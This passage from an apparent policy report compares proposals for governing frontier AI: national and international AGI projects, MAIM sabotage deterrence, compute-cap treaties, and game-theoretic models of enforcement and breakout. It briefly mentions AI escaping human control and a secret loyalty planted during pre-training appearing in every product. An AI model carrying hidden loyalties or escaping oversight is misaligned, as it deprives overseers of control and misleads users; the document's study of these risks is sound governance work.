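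A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. Private companies could adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could bar the project from buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. But without the need for income that leads competing companies to sell access, a monopoly would do so only because a law required it. Governments can change laws, and Hadshar and Davidson had found no convincing answer to what would make a project obey its rules once it was more powerful than the people enforcing them.

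### A tentative conclusion, and replies to it

Because of these dangers, Hadshar and Davidson lean weakly against centralising. They consider the overall effect very unclear, and think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends heavily on how likely people are to lose control of AI. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose that a single project would halve this risk, and that a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as an AI takeover. If the risk were 10%, the project would cut it by 5 percentage points, so it would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of dictatorship by less than 5 points. If the risk were 40%, that limit would be 20 points. Someone who accepted the rest of their argument but thought the risk was much higher could therefore reach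 the opposite conclusion.

Another reply is that bureaucracy could be an advantage, because a slow and cautious government project would give researchers more time to make AI safe. This argument has some force for those who want a slower pace, but paperwork would slow safety research as well. The delay would also use up the American lead without slowing China.

Some people think centralisation will happen anyway because only one organisation will be able to afford the largest training runs. They conclude that planning a good version early is better than improvising one in a crisis. Hadshar and Davidson answer that the number of projects depends on revenue as well as costs. If a model costs $10 billion to train and the market is worth $30 billion, two companies can split the revenue and each still make a profit. Costs would have to grow faster than revenue before only one could survive.

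A more serious version of the argument is that the first company to reach recursive self-improvement might pull so far ahead that it became a monopoly without any law making it one. Hadshar and Davidson propose several ways to prevent this, including cheap access to nearly the best models and a duty to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of the leader's best. Effective compute is the number of FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. At ChinaTalk's rate, a tenfold difference equals about 11 months of progress, so rivals could always start from a model less than a year behind. That gap might be tolerable at today's pace. If AI were designing its successors, the leader might make the same progress in only a few weeks.

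### A bid for sole control invites sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that rival countries would not stand by while one government tried to build superintelligence for itself. Rivals would have reason to stop the project whether or not they expected it to work, because success would leave them at that government's mercy and a loss of control would harm everyone.

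"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A rival could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. The paper argues that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke this response, partly because its huge data centres would be visible from space. Merging companies into one project might also make an attack easier, by gathering their work at a few sites and revealing what the government intended.

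A calculation with invented numbers shows what the threat of sabotage depends on. Suppose China believes an American project has a 50% chance of leaving China subordinate, which it values at −60, and a 20% chance of escaping human control, which it values at −100. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 50. Sabotage with a 50% chance of stopping the project would reduce that loss by 25, so China should attempt it whenever it expects less harm than that from retaliation. If the United States protected its sites so well that sabotage would work only one time in five, the reduction would fall to 10. Secret sabotage is attractive because it may bring no retaliation, while bombing a data centre on American soil would risk a war between nuclear powers.

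Critics doubt that these conditions hold. Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a government may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence or whether sabotage has worked. David Abecassis, who later worked on the MIRI treaty, argued that the proposed trigger, an attempt at recursive self-improvement, might come too late for anyone to react. Corrupting a training run may also only delay it, because the developer can restart from a saved copy.

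MAIM also requires more of governments than nuclear deterrence, which only requires them not to launch an attack, something they usually have little reason to do. Under MAIM, they must give up a technology that they and their companies badly want, without an agreed line between ordinary progress and a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued in a reply that deterrence can work without perfect information or exact lines. That is probably true of a threat to sabotage, but a threat to bomb is much less convincing because a government would need to be very sure of its information before taking that risk.

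The argument is still strong against a project that openly seeks sole control. Even a government that doubts MAIM is a stable system can see that a rival would try to steal the project's weights, damage its equipment and recruit its staff. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that countries make the situation safer by stating clearly what would provoke them, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. A government that let rivals inspect its national project would already be partway to an agreement with them.

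### The Pre-Training Project

A narrower design is meant to keep the benefit of a merger without most of the power a merger would concentrate. Forethought suggests a centralised project that may only pre-train models and test their safety, and must share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. A more detailed version, the Pre-Training Project, divides the work as follows.

| Only the project | More than five competing companies |
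|---|---|
| Pre-training with more effective compute than before | Further training for particular uses |
| Tests for catastrophic risks | Safety tests for each use |
| Post-training needed for those tests, or to make AI agents that help with its own research | Software around the models, products and sale of access |

It would be illegal for the project to do anything else, such as sell products to the public, charge monopoly prices or use its models for lobbying. The 1946 consultants proposed a similar limit, though their Authority would also have run power reactors.

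The limit on everyone else would apply to effective compute, so algorithmic progress would not loosen it as it would a fixed cap on FLOP. Suppose the limit is 5 × 10²⁶ and a company's methods are five times as efficient as those of the reference year. The company may use 10²⁶ FLOP. If the efficiency of its methods then triples, it may use only about 3.3 × 10²⁵. But officials would have to know how efficient each company's methods were, and companies guard that information closely. A model's perplexity might be a useful substitute, since it already reflects better methods.

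No American company could then gain on another by rushing a larger pre-training run. But they could all still use reinforcement learning and other post-training, and in Kaplan's comparison o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o on Epoch AI's capability index with almost the same perplexity. Companies that could no longer compete on pre-training would spend more on these methods, as they might under a limit on perplexity. They could also use each new model to speed up their own research. The companies would still need a waiting period or a capability test, so the design would reduce the need for shared limits but not remove it.

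Sharing the models would bring back the problem of theft. If the project and five companies each held a copy of the weights and each had a 10% yearly risk of losing it, the chance of at least one theft would be about 47%, higher than for five separate companies. It would be safer for the project to keep the weights on its own servers and let companies adapt the models there, but the project could then see what its customers were doing and cut them off at will. Chinese developers could still learn from the companies' products by distillation, and the race with China would otherwise be the same as under any national project.

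The project would keep three kinds of power that the rules could limit but not remove. It would choose when to release a model, and if testing took 90 days, it would have the world's best AI research agents to itself during that time. It would decide which companies received the model and on what terms. It would also choose the training data, so a mistake or a secret loyalty introduced during pre-training could appear in every company's products at once.

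Offering all customers equal terms and placing outside evaluators inside the project would help with the first two. The companies would be the main defence against the third, because they would still have engineers, money and a reason to expose faults, which few people outside a full monopoly would have. But their position would weaken over time. People learn frontier pre-training by doing it, and after several years almost everyone with that skill would work for the project. If the government then broke its promises, the companies would find it very hard to start again on their own.

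## One international project above a limit that binds everyone else

A national project cannot end the race between countries, because no government can shut down another country's AI companies. Several proposals would instead put rival countries inside a single project and forbid everyone else from building AI above a limit. The 1946 plan for atomic energy had the same structure, but it covered uranium and reactors rather than large training runs.

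### The Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes creating the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member governments would ban all other training runs above a compute cap, with a suggested level of 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty used the same number but exempted no project.

Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a monopoly because they thought tests of a finished model come too late. A model might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, so somebody has to watch each large run and be able to stop it. They concluded that this requires a single facility, but their argument doesn't show that. Inspectors could also watch runs at several sites, as they would under the MIRI draft, though a single site would be easier to watch.

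Governments would order cloud companies to refuse runs above the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues expected this to require no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. That tracking would miss a company that trains on its own chips, such as Google, or a government that uses its own machines. For the longer term, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a directory of advanced chips. Members would also deny chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

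The consortium would deliberately work slowly, starting with models about as capable as GPT-4 and looking for designs that its researchers could prove safe. They would build something more capable only after finding such a proof, and would pause if they couldn't find one. Hausenloy and colleagues warned that a safer design might also get the same ability out of a smaller model, so anyone who applied it to a large model would have a much more powerful one. They therefore wanted the consortium to vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member countries.

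Any country could join, and the United States and China might lead the first group. All members would enforce the cap, but only selected scientists would see the most advanced research. The consortium would choose these scientists for their expertise, after security checks, and keep some balance between countries. It would work at a neutral site, perhaps in Singapore, with no connection to the internet. Staff would accept monitoring of their private lives and a ban on similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues also considered a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would allow more variety in research but be harder to secure.

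The Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, has been cited as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets, but it is a poor example. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. A consortium would also have to admit scientists from countries that spy on each other.

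Members would share what the consortium produced. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the first results to come from AI built for one scientific task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such discoveries cost almost nothing to pass on, so every member could have them. General-purpose AI would come later and might automate a large part of the economy. Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that members would then have to divide the profits fairly, but gave no formula.

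Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that their paper did not address whether governments would agree to the plan or what laws would enforce it. It also has no voting rules or budget. They imagined that the United States and a few other countries would pass national bans, which could then grow into a treaty. Their main precedent for the treaty was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry had substitutes for those chemicals, but AI built for single tasks would replace only part of what companies hope to earn from general-purpose models, so a ban would meet much stronger resistance.

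### Miotti's treaty

Andrea Miotti drafted a treaty that sorts AI systems by training compute in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²¹ FLOP | No duties under the treaty |
| 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers and users must show safeguards, such as outside audits |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on development, transfer, possession and use |

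The ban covers both military and civilian systems. Taken literally, it would also outlaw GPT-4 and other models that millions of people already used, whereas MIRI's draft lets people keep running them. Miotti's treaty separately bans human-level AI, however little compute it needs. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap as methods improved.

Members would report suspected breaches to the United Nations Security Council. The United States and China could each veto any response, as the Soviet Union could have in the 1940s.

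The treaty text asks governments to negotiate an agency that would enforce the rules and research how to control highly powerful AI. The agency could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The text does not name an exempt developer. *Taking control*, a policy paper from the same period, makes the exemption explicit by allowing only the consortium to build above the cap (Miotti, 2023). Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign such a treaty within a year of Britain's November 2023 AI safety summit, but three years later none existed.

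### A cap with one exemption

An exclusive project is a compute cap with one exemption. Without the exemption, it would be close to the MIRI treaty. Governments would still have to register chips, find hidden clusters, lower the cap as methods improved and respond to breaches, and exempting one project does not make any of these jobs easier.

Exempting one international project may make the limit on everyone else less effective over time. If the limit applied to everyone, researchers would have few large models to experiment on, which might slow algorithmic progress. An exempt consortium would keep experimenting at large scale, and some of its discoveries would probably leak. Suppose algorithmic efficiency outside the consortium improved 1.5-fold a year with no exemption and threefold a year with leaks. After five years, a training run at the limit would match one that used about 8 times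 as much compute with the old methods in the first case, and about 240 times as much in the second. These rates are guesses, but they illustrate how much an exemption could weaken the limit if the consortium kept its secrets badly.

The exemption also creates work that a cap on everyone would avoid. Governments would have to choose a site for the project, pay for it, guard it, appoint its leaders, decide when it could train a larger model and divide the results. In *Taking control*, Miotti would let the consortium set and update the cap, so the only developer allowed above the limit would also decide how strict it was for everyone else. A separate body could set the limit instead, but it and the consortium would need to share sensitive information about new training methods.

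In return, governments would gain a place to study models more capable than anyone else was allowed to build. This matters if researchers can only learn to control powerful AI by working on it. Amodei made a similar argument in 2026 against having paused in 2023. Members would also have something to lose by leaving, and researchers whose work the cap had outlawed could do it legally at the project. The scientific preserves suggested alongside the hardwired pause would offer some of the same benefits on a smaller scale.

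### Whether the limit should bind the consortium too

A training run that is too dangerous for a company may also be too dangerous for a consortium. MIRI traces the danger to present methods of building AI, and good governance does not change those methods. *Article I* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, would forbid every member to develop superintelligence "by any means". This would also rule out a joint project by the members.

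Miotti replied that the consortium would build such a system only with positive evidence that it was safe. He complained that the companies' voluntary policies of 2023 let development continue until a test showed danger. He wanted developers instead to show beforehand that the risk was acceptably low, as regulators require for nuclear reactors. He admitted that AI experts did not know how to show this, so the consortium would at first be nearly as restricted as everyone else. Its exemption would matter only once the science improved.

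Much of the disagreement is about how much of the danger comes from haste. Suppose a hurried developer has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a careful one 5%, as in the earlier two-developer game. Exempting one careful project would then remove most of the danger of a race. But if careful work with present methods still carried a 50% chance of disaster, the exemption would be reckless. Small risks also add up over repeated attempts. A project that ran a 2% risk with each new model would have about an 18% chance of disaster over ten models.

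The other difficulty is who judges the evidence. *Taking control* leaves that judgement to the consortium's own researchers and world leaders. People who joined a project to build safe superintelligence may be too ready to believe that they have succeeded. A public statement on superintelligence, quoted in *The perpetual technological cage*, would keep a ban in place until there was broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. Those conditions would also bind a consortium, and they put the judgement outside it. MIRI's drafters differ from Miotti's 2023 position mainly in wanting the halt first and a project later, if at all.

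Miotti has more recently campaigned for a ban. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, he argued for a worldwide ban on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower people. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* summarises a 2026 request by ControlAI, the nonprofit he founded, that Canada negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. Neither the podcast's summary nor the tracker's mentions a consortium. He may still support the exemption, since a short summary could easily omit it and his 2023 treaty combined it with a prohibition. A ban alone is a simpler request, because governments can agree to it without deciding who would run a project.

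### A coalition of democracies

Hausenloy and colleagues imagined the United States and China founding the consortium together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead describes a project that democracies would found and the United States would largely control. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. Leaving Taiwan out might make it easier for China to join later.

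The model is Intelsat, an international organisation that set up and owned the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers it to the Manhattan Project and to CERN, the European physics laboratory, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Intelsat began in 1964 under an interim agreement that gave the United States about 61% of the shares. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and limited each member to 40% of the votes. The example is encouraging for power-sharing, because the United States later accepted a smaller role, but less so for maintaining a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and its allies founded their own network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

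Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the reasons for much of the design. The people who govern the first AGI project would decide whose instructions its systems follow. If those systems quickly designed superintelligence, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from catching up. It would then be a world government in practice, whether or not anyone had planned one. Forethought considers this possible, not certain, and recommends features that would matter most if it happened:

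- Several governments should share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.
- The arrangement should be temporary. The draft treaty would expire five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, and members would negotiate a permanent one by then.
- Voting shares should be fixed. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

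The case for limiting control to democracies is more disputable. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only one. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The survey is relevant to the risk of dictatorship, but the comparison of magnitudes is weaker because it covers only how many people have a say, not what happens to those who don't. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population.

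### How far it would exclude other developers

Forethought's outline says members would ban all frontier training outside the project. In the detailed design, members would agree only to stop training frontier models for AI research and development. Under the draft treaty, members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved the run and could check that the model would not meaningfully automate AI research.

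That limit is a thousand times higher than Miotti's and twice the size of the largest training run on public record, so no developer on that record would have needed the project's permission. The project could lower the limit as methods improved, and it would probably have to lower it immediately.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises an argument that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research. Companies could then go on improving models for uses such as forecasting, which would give industry less reason to resist and countries less reason to race. The argument's author is unsure whether such a narrow restriction is technically possible. There is good reason for doubt, because an AI that is excellent at programming and mathematics is already useful for AI research.

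The project would also speed AI up at first. It would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. At the rate implied by ChinaTalk's figures, this would add roughly 5 to 11 months to the lead. The design accepts an earlier arrival of AGI in exchange for a project with enough of a lead to stop and start. The consortium of 2023 would instead gain time by holding everyone back, which is slower but does not depend on a government choosing to give up a lead it had paid heavily for.

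### Who would control the votes

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States would hold 52%, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or changing the principles it follows, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

The effect depends on whether the two thirds is a share of all equity or of the votes that countries can cast, which the design leaves open. Companies could buy some of the 23% of shares offered to later investors, but would get no votes. If the two thirds is a share of equity, the United States and the other eight founders together have 67%, barely enough. If it is a share of votes, and companies had bought the whole 23%, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. The United States could then pass the voting test alone, and only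 the need for support from five other founders would restrain it. The appended draft treaty leaves out that second requirement. A cap on the American share of votes would fix the problem, and Intelsat's permanent agreement had one.

Two physical safeguards would support the voting rules. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The author admits that the United States might refuse this, and suggests as an alternative that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

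The founders would also divide the key to the model's encrypted weights, perhaps using Shamir's Secret Sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each founder receives one point on the line. If the line is y = 7 + 3x, three founders might hold (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). A founder with only one point can't work out the secret, because lines through that point cross the axis at every height, but any two founders can combine their points to find the line and the secret, 7. To require points from six of nine founders, the project would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

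Dividing the key protects the stored file better than the running model. Chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, and half of those chips would be in the United States. A government willing to break the treaty might copy the weights while the model was in use, so the plan needs secure chips as well as a divided key.

### Sharing the benefits

An international project has to persuade outsiders to stop racing, and Forethought would do this mainly by offering benefits. A country that stayed out but did not exceed the limit or attack members would be "in good standing". It could buy access to some models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate that country's sovereignty. Countries that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade with the project.

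The table shows what the shares would be if the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, a figure invented for illustration.

| Who receives it | Share of profit | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | About $1,530 |
| Eight other founders | 15% | About $360 |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | About $12 |
| Later investors | 23% | Depends on who buys |

Countries would receive half of the third share in equal amounts and the other half in proportion to population. The founders would pay for their shares and risk losing their money, so some difference is fair. Still, $12 a year is unlikely to persuade China to give up frontier AI. Access to the models and the promise about sovereignty would probably matter far more.

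The two-developer game suggests why sharing can slow a race, and how much sharing might be necessary. In that game, a developer that went fast alone expected 60 points, against 42.5 if both were careful. If the winner must give the loser 22 of its 100 points, a developer that goes fast alone expects 0.8 × 78 − 0.2 × 100 = 42.4, so it no longer gains by doing so. But if both race, neither gains by being careful alone, so each developer also has to trust that the other will be careful. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, sharing reduces the enmity between teams.

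This works only if the winner keeps its promise. A project with superintelligence could ignore a treaty, and outsiders would hold neither the switches nor part of the key. Forethought wants credible reassurances for outsiders but has no strong mechanism for making them so. Outsiders might ask for their own switches or regular inspections. Gromyko's complaint about American control of the atomic authority would apply more strongly here, because the United States would hold an outright majority and China could buy at most a minority stake.

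### The author's doubts

Forethought compares the project with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| American government project | Less power for one country; perhaps a larger lead | More bureaucracy; harder to keep secure |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing; better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
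| Project led by the United Nations | More feasible; no Security Council deadlock | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

The author tentatively judges such a project the best feasible option, and worries most about bad decisions, bureaucracy and abuse of power. Hadshar and Davidson, also writing for Forethought, leaned weakly against a single Western project because of the power it would hold. Giving allies votes would reduce that danger but would not restore the competition that Hadshar and Davidson valued.

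In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports growing hesitation. The author now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software would speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. Forethought published the series as unfinished work that it does not plan to continue, and the author expects most of the specific numbers to be wrong.

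A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that with many member countries, it might be impossible to stop the technology from spreading, and thought this alone could outweigh the benefits. The divided key would partly protect the weights, but not the training methods, which staff would know.

### A multinational project that excludes nobody

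Governments could build AI together without restricting anyone else. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposed a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little money and compute to keep up alone. They want these countries to be independent, and fear that they will either rely on American or Chinese models, whose owners could cut them off, or avoid those models and fall behind. (Adrien Abecassis, the first author, is not the David Abecassis who worked on the MIRI treaty.)

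The partnership would pool computing, staff and data. Abecassis and colleagues cite estimates that in October 2025 the United States had about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in large clusters, China had 231,000 and the rest of the G7 group of rich democracies had 79,000. At half their peak speed, 79,000 H100s would need almost five months to repeat the largest training run on public record. That is possible, but it would leave no computing for experiments, so the plan depends on new data centres that the European Union hopes to finish by 2027. The blueprint projects that one leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, and other forecasts are much higher. Members would share costs and licences. As for staff, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

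The blueprint doesn't limit what other developers may build, so if the partnership succeeded, it would be one more competitor near the frontier. *Racing to the Precipice* shows why that could be harmful. In the simplest version of its model, where no team knows anyone's capability, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from zero to 33% when μ is 2 and the teams are completely hostile. The partnership might be less hostile than that, since it is meant to compete on reliability and responsible conduct, in the hope of attracting researchers and influencing rivals. But the blueprint also argues that the window is closing and governments need to move fast, which is the kind of urgency that participants in a race usually feel.

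The partnership could still help bring about a shared project. Forethought suggests that allies might threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European consortium that broke the American hold on airliners, unless the United States gave them a real say. A working partnership would make that threat believable. But once the partnership had its own staff, data centres and customers, its members might prefer to keep it rather than join a shared project.

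Several projects can also coexist under a limit. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a July 2026 proposal from a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the major powers. Companies in several countries would build towards superintelligence slowly, and would be open about everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work. No single body would hold all the power, and rivals could find each other's mistakes. But if companies published their training methods, anyone with hidden chips could use those methods, so the slowdown would need better control of chips than a consortium that kept its methods secret would.

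## What each approach must enforce, and whose power it increases

The two historical regimes and the five kinds of AI proposal differ widely on the four questions. They would also end in different ways, which matters because a race can resume as soon as a limit lapses.

| Arrangement | Who is bound | How others find and answer a breach | Race that remains | Who gains power | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
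| Atomic plan of 1946 (never adopted) | Every nation and company | Any mine or plant outside the Authority is a breach; fixed penalties, no veto | Little, unless a government seizes plants | The Authority, and the United States during the transition | No end date |
| Naval treaties, 1922–1936 | Five naval powers | Official notices, attachés and spies; others protest or leave | Uncapped types of ship | Britain and the United States, with Japan dominant near home | Two years' notice; limits lapsed in 1936 |
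| MIRI draft treaty | Every member, with no exempt project | Chip registers and inspectors; sanctions, then sabotage | Better use of existing models; readiness to leave | The United States and China | When researchers can show that going further is safe, or with 12 months' notice |
| Hardwired pause | Everyone who needs advanced chips | Checks on factories and old chips; loss of supplies | Better use of approved models; independent chipmaking | Chipmaking countries and owners of approved models | When secret or outside programmes catch up, perhaps after a decade |
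| Company thresholds | Developers in one country, if a law requires it | Embedded evaluators; no agreed penalties yet | The race with China, and everything below the limit | Evaluators and regulators | Each limit lifts when developers meet its conditions |
| One national project | Every other developer in that country | National law | The race with other countries | The project and its government | When the government changes the law |
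| One international project | Everyone except the project | Chip controls; loss of trade | Countries outside, and members competing for control | The members with the most votes | When the project can show safety (2023 plans); by 2045 at the latest (Forethought) |

A known end date encourages parties to prepare for the end of an agreement, as Japan did when it designed the *Yamato* while the naval limits were still in force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that AI developers would do the same if they were confident that governments would not renew an agreement. The limits might then have to cover preparation as well as training, which would make them harder to enforce. An agreement that ends when developers meet certain conditions has no fixed end date, but somebody has to judge whether they have met them.

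Chips also pile up while developers wait, so progress after a pause can be faster than before it. Whether this makes a pause safer depends on its timing. In the model of a single laboratory in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), danger builds up for as long as a capable model exists. A 12-month pause at the start adds little danger because the first model is fairly harmless, and the extra chips later let the laboratory pass through the dangerous levels faster. The pause prevents about seven times as much exposure to danger as it adds. A pause that starts after about month 13 makes things worse. These results assume that fast progress is not much more dangerous than slow progress, which people who want a pause usually dispute.

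### How large a penalty has to be

The earlier two-developer game gives a rough idea of how much enforcement each remedy needs. Two careful developers expect 42.5 points each, and two fast ones expect 20 each. If only one goes fast, it expects 60 and its careful rival expects −20.

Suppose both developers have signed a cap that obliges them to be careful. Let p now be the chance that inspectors catch a breach, and F the penalty in points, so a developer that cheats loses p × F on average. If the rival complies, cheating raises a developer's payoff from 42.5 to 60, so p × F must be at least 17.5 to deter it. If the rival cheats, cheating too raises the payoff from −20 to 20, so p × F must be at least 40. If p × F is between 17.5 and 40, the cap holds only while each developer trusts the other to comply.

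Under a monopoly, A is the approved project and B may not build. A has no rival for the 100-point prize, so it expects 90 points if it is careful and only 60 if it hurries. The main attraction of a monopoly is that the project has no reason to cut corners. But B cannot win and still faces a 5% risk of a disaster in which it would lose 100 points, so it expects −5. If B broke the limit and went fast, it would expect 60, so the penalty has to average 65 points to remove B's incentive to do so.

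Both arrangements are worth 85 points in total. The cap divides them equally, while the monopoly gives 90 to A and −5 to B, so B needs much more deterring under the monopoly.

The project can lower the necessary penalty by sharing the prize. If it promises B half, B expects 42.5 from complying and the necessary penalty falls back to 17.5. Smaller shares help much less. Forethought's international project sets aside 10% of its profits for all countries in good standing. Even if B received the whole 10%, the penalty would have to average 55.5.

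A long lead for the project also helps, because breaking the limit gains B only 65 × w points, where w is B's chance of overtaking the project. That gain falls below 17.5 points once w is under about 27%.

| Arrangement | Average penalty needed (p × F) | Chance of being caught needed if F = 100 | If F = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, rival complies | 17.5 | 17.5% | 35% |
| Cap, rival cheats | 40 | 40% | 80% |
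| Monopoly, nothing shared | 65 | 65% | Certainty is not enough |
| Monopoly, 10% shared | 55.5 | 55.5% | Certainty is not enough |
| Monopoly, equal shares | 17.5 | 17.5% | 35% |
| Monopoly, nothing shared, outsider has a 27% chance of winning | About 17.5 | About 17.5% | About 35% |

In an article for Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States and China should jointly back the world's best AI laboratory, a proposal close to the equal-shares case. They point out that coming second could mean annihilation if a war followed, which makes the payoff for losing negative in the game. If that payoff is −50, the average penalty has to reach about 41 under a cap whose members all comply, and 112.5 under a monopoly that shares nothing.

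These numbers are invented, and several of the assumptions behind them are generous. The assumptions are that the developers are equally able, that each cares only about its own points, and that the sanctioned project really is careful. It is also assumed that a lone cheat always wins under the cap, and that B always wins under the monopoly unless the project has a lead. The most doubtful assumption is that the others can still punish a cheat that has won a permanent lead. If they cannot, F is close to zero in the case that matters most.

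Stopping a breach in time is therefore more effective than punishing it afterwards. Suppose inspectors who catch a cheat can also end its project, leaving the cheat with what it would have had from complying, minus a small penalty of 10 points. A 64% chance of being caught is then enough to protect the cap, while the monopoly that shares nothing needs an 87% chance.

### When the penalty is the end of the agreement

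Rivals cannot easily fine each other, but each can threaten to start building again. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses this threat in its model of a pause between two countries. In its main example, a country's payoff is 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that nobody answers, and 1.0 from an open race, which resumes if the cheating is caught in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because the expected payoff from cheating then falls to 2.5. That chance is encouragingly low, but it only deters governments that reason this way, and one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

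The same threat works for a cap in the two-developer game. A developer caught cheating gets 20 instead of 60, so a 44% chance of being caught is enough to protect the cap. The threat fails when B is outside a monopoly that shares nothing. B then expects −5 from complying and 20 from an open race, so it would gain if the agreement collapsed. B would prefer the agreement only if the project shared at least 26% of the prize, or was so far ahead that B had less than about a 19% chance of winning an open race.

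The party making the threat must also be willing to carry it out. If racing is very dangerous, a government that discovers a breach might do better to keep waiting and hope that the cheat's project does not end in catastrophe. *Agreements Have a Clock* also runs its game with the much higher risks from its own scenario, in which an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. In this version, the leader's threat is not credible for the first six months of the pause, until safety research has made a race survivable. The agreement works from about month 6 to month 10, then fails because a breakout becomes faster as the pause goes on. The people most worried about AI should therefore be the most sceptical of a treaty that relies on the threat of a new race.

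### Breakout

The less time a party would need to break out of an agreement, openly or in secret, the faster the others must notice and respond.

Caps tend to narrow the gap in AI capability between countries, because the leader stops at the limit and others can catch up to it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes how a country outside the agreement that had been far behind could roughly match the leading members with only enough chips for one training run at the limit. It puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-sized one at 12 months. A low cap would make catching up easier, since a smaller data centre would be enough. Members that keep large data centres under inspection, as the MIRI draft allows, would not have to build anything.

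*Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how long a country would take to catch up with a leader that had paused. Its figures describe a scenario and are not meant as estimates for the real countries.

| Position of the country that cheats | Months to catch up, if it cheats at the start | After 12 months of pause | After 24 months of pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, with less compute | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
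| Six months behind, with equal compute | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Level with the leader | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker country needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as it catches up. A country that matches the leader's compute does its own research and does not slow down in this way. Deterring such a country takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The times get shorter with each row of the calendar because compute doubles every six months in the model, even though nobody's AI has improved.

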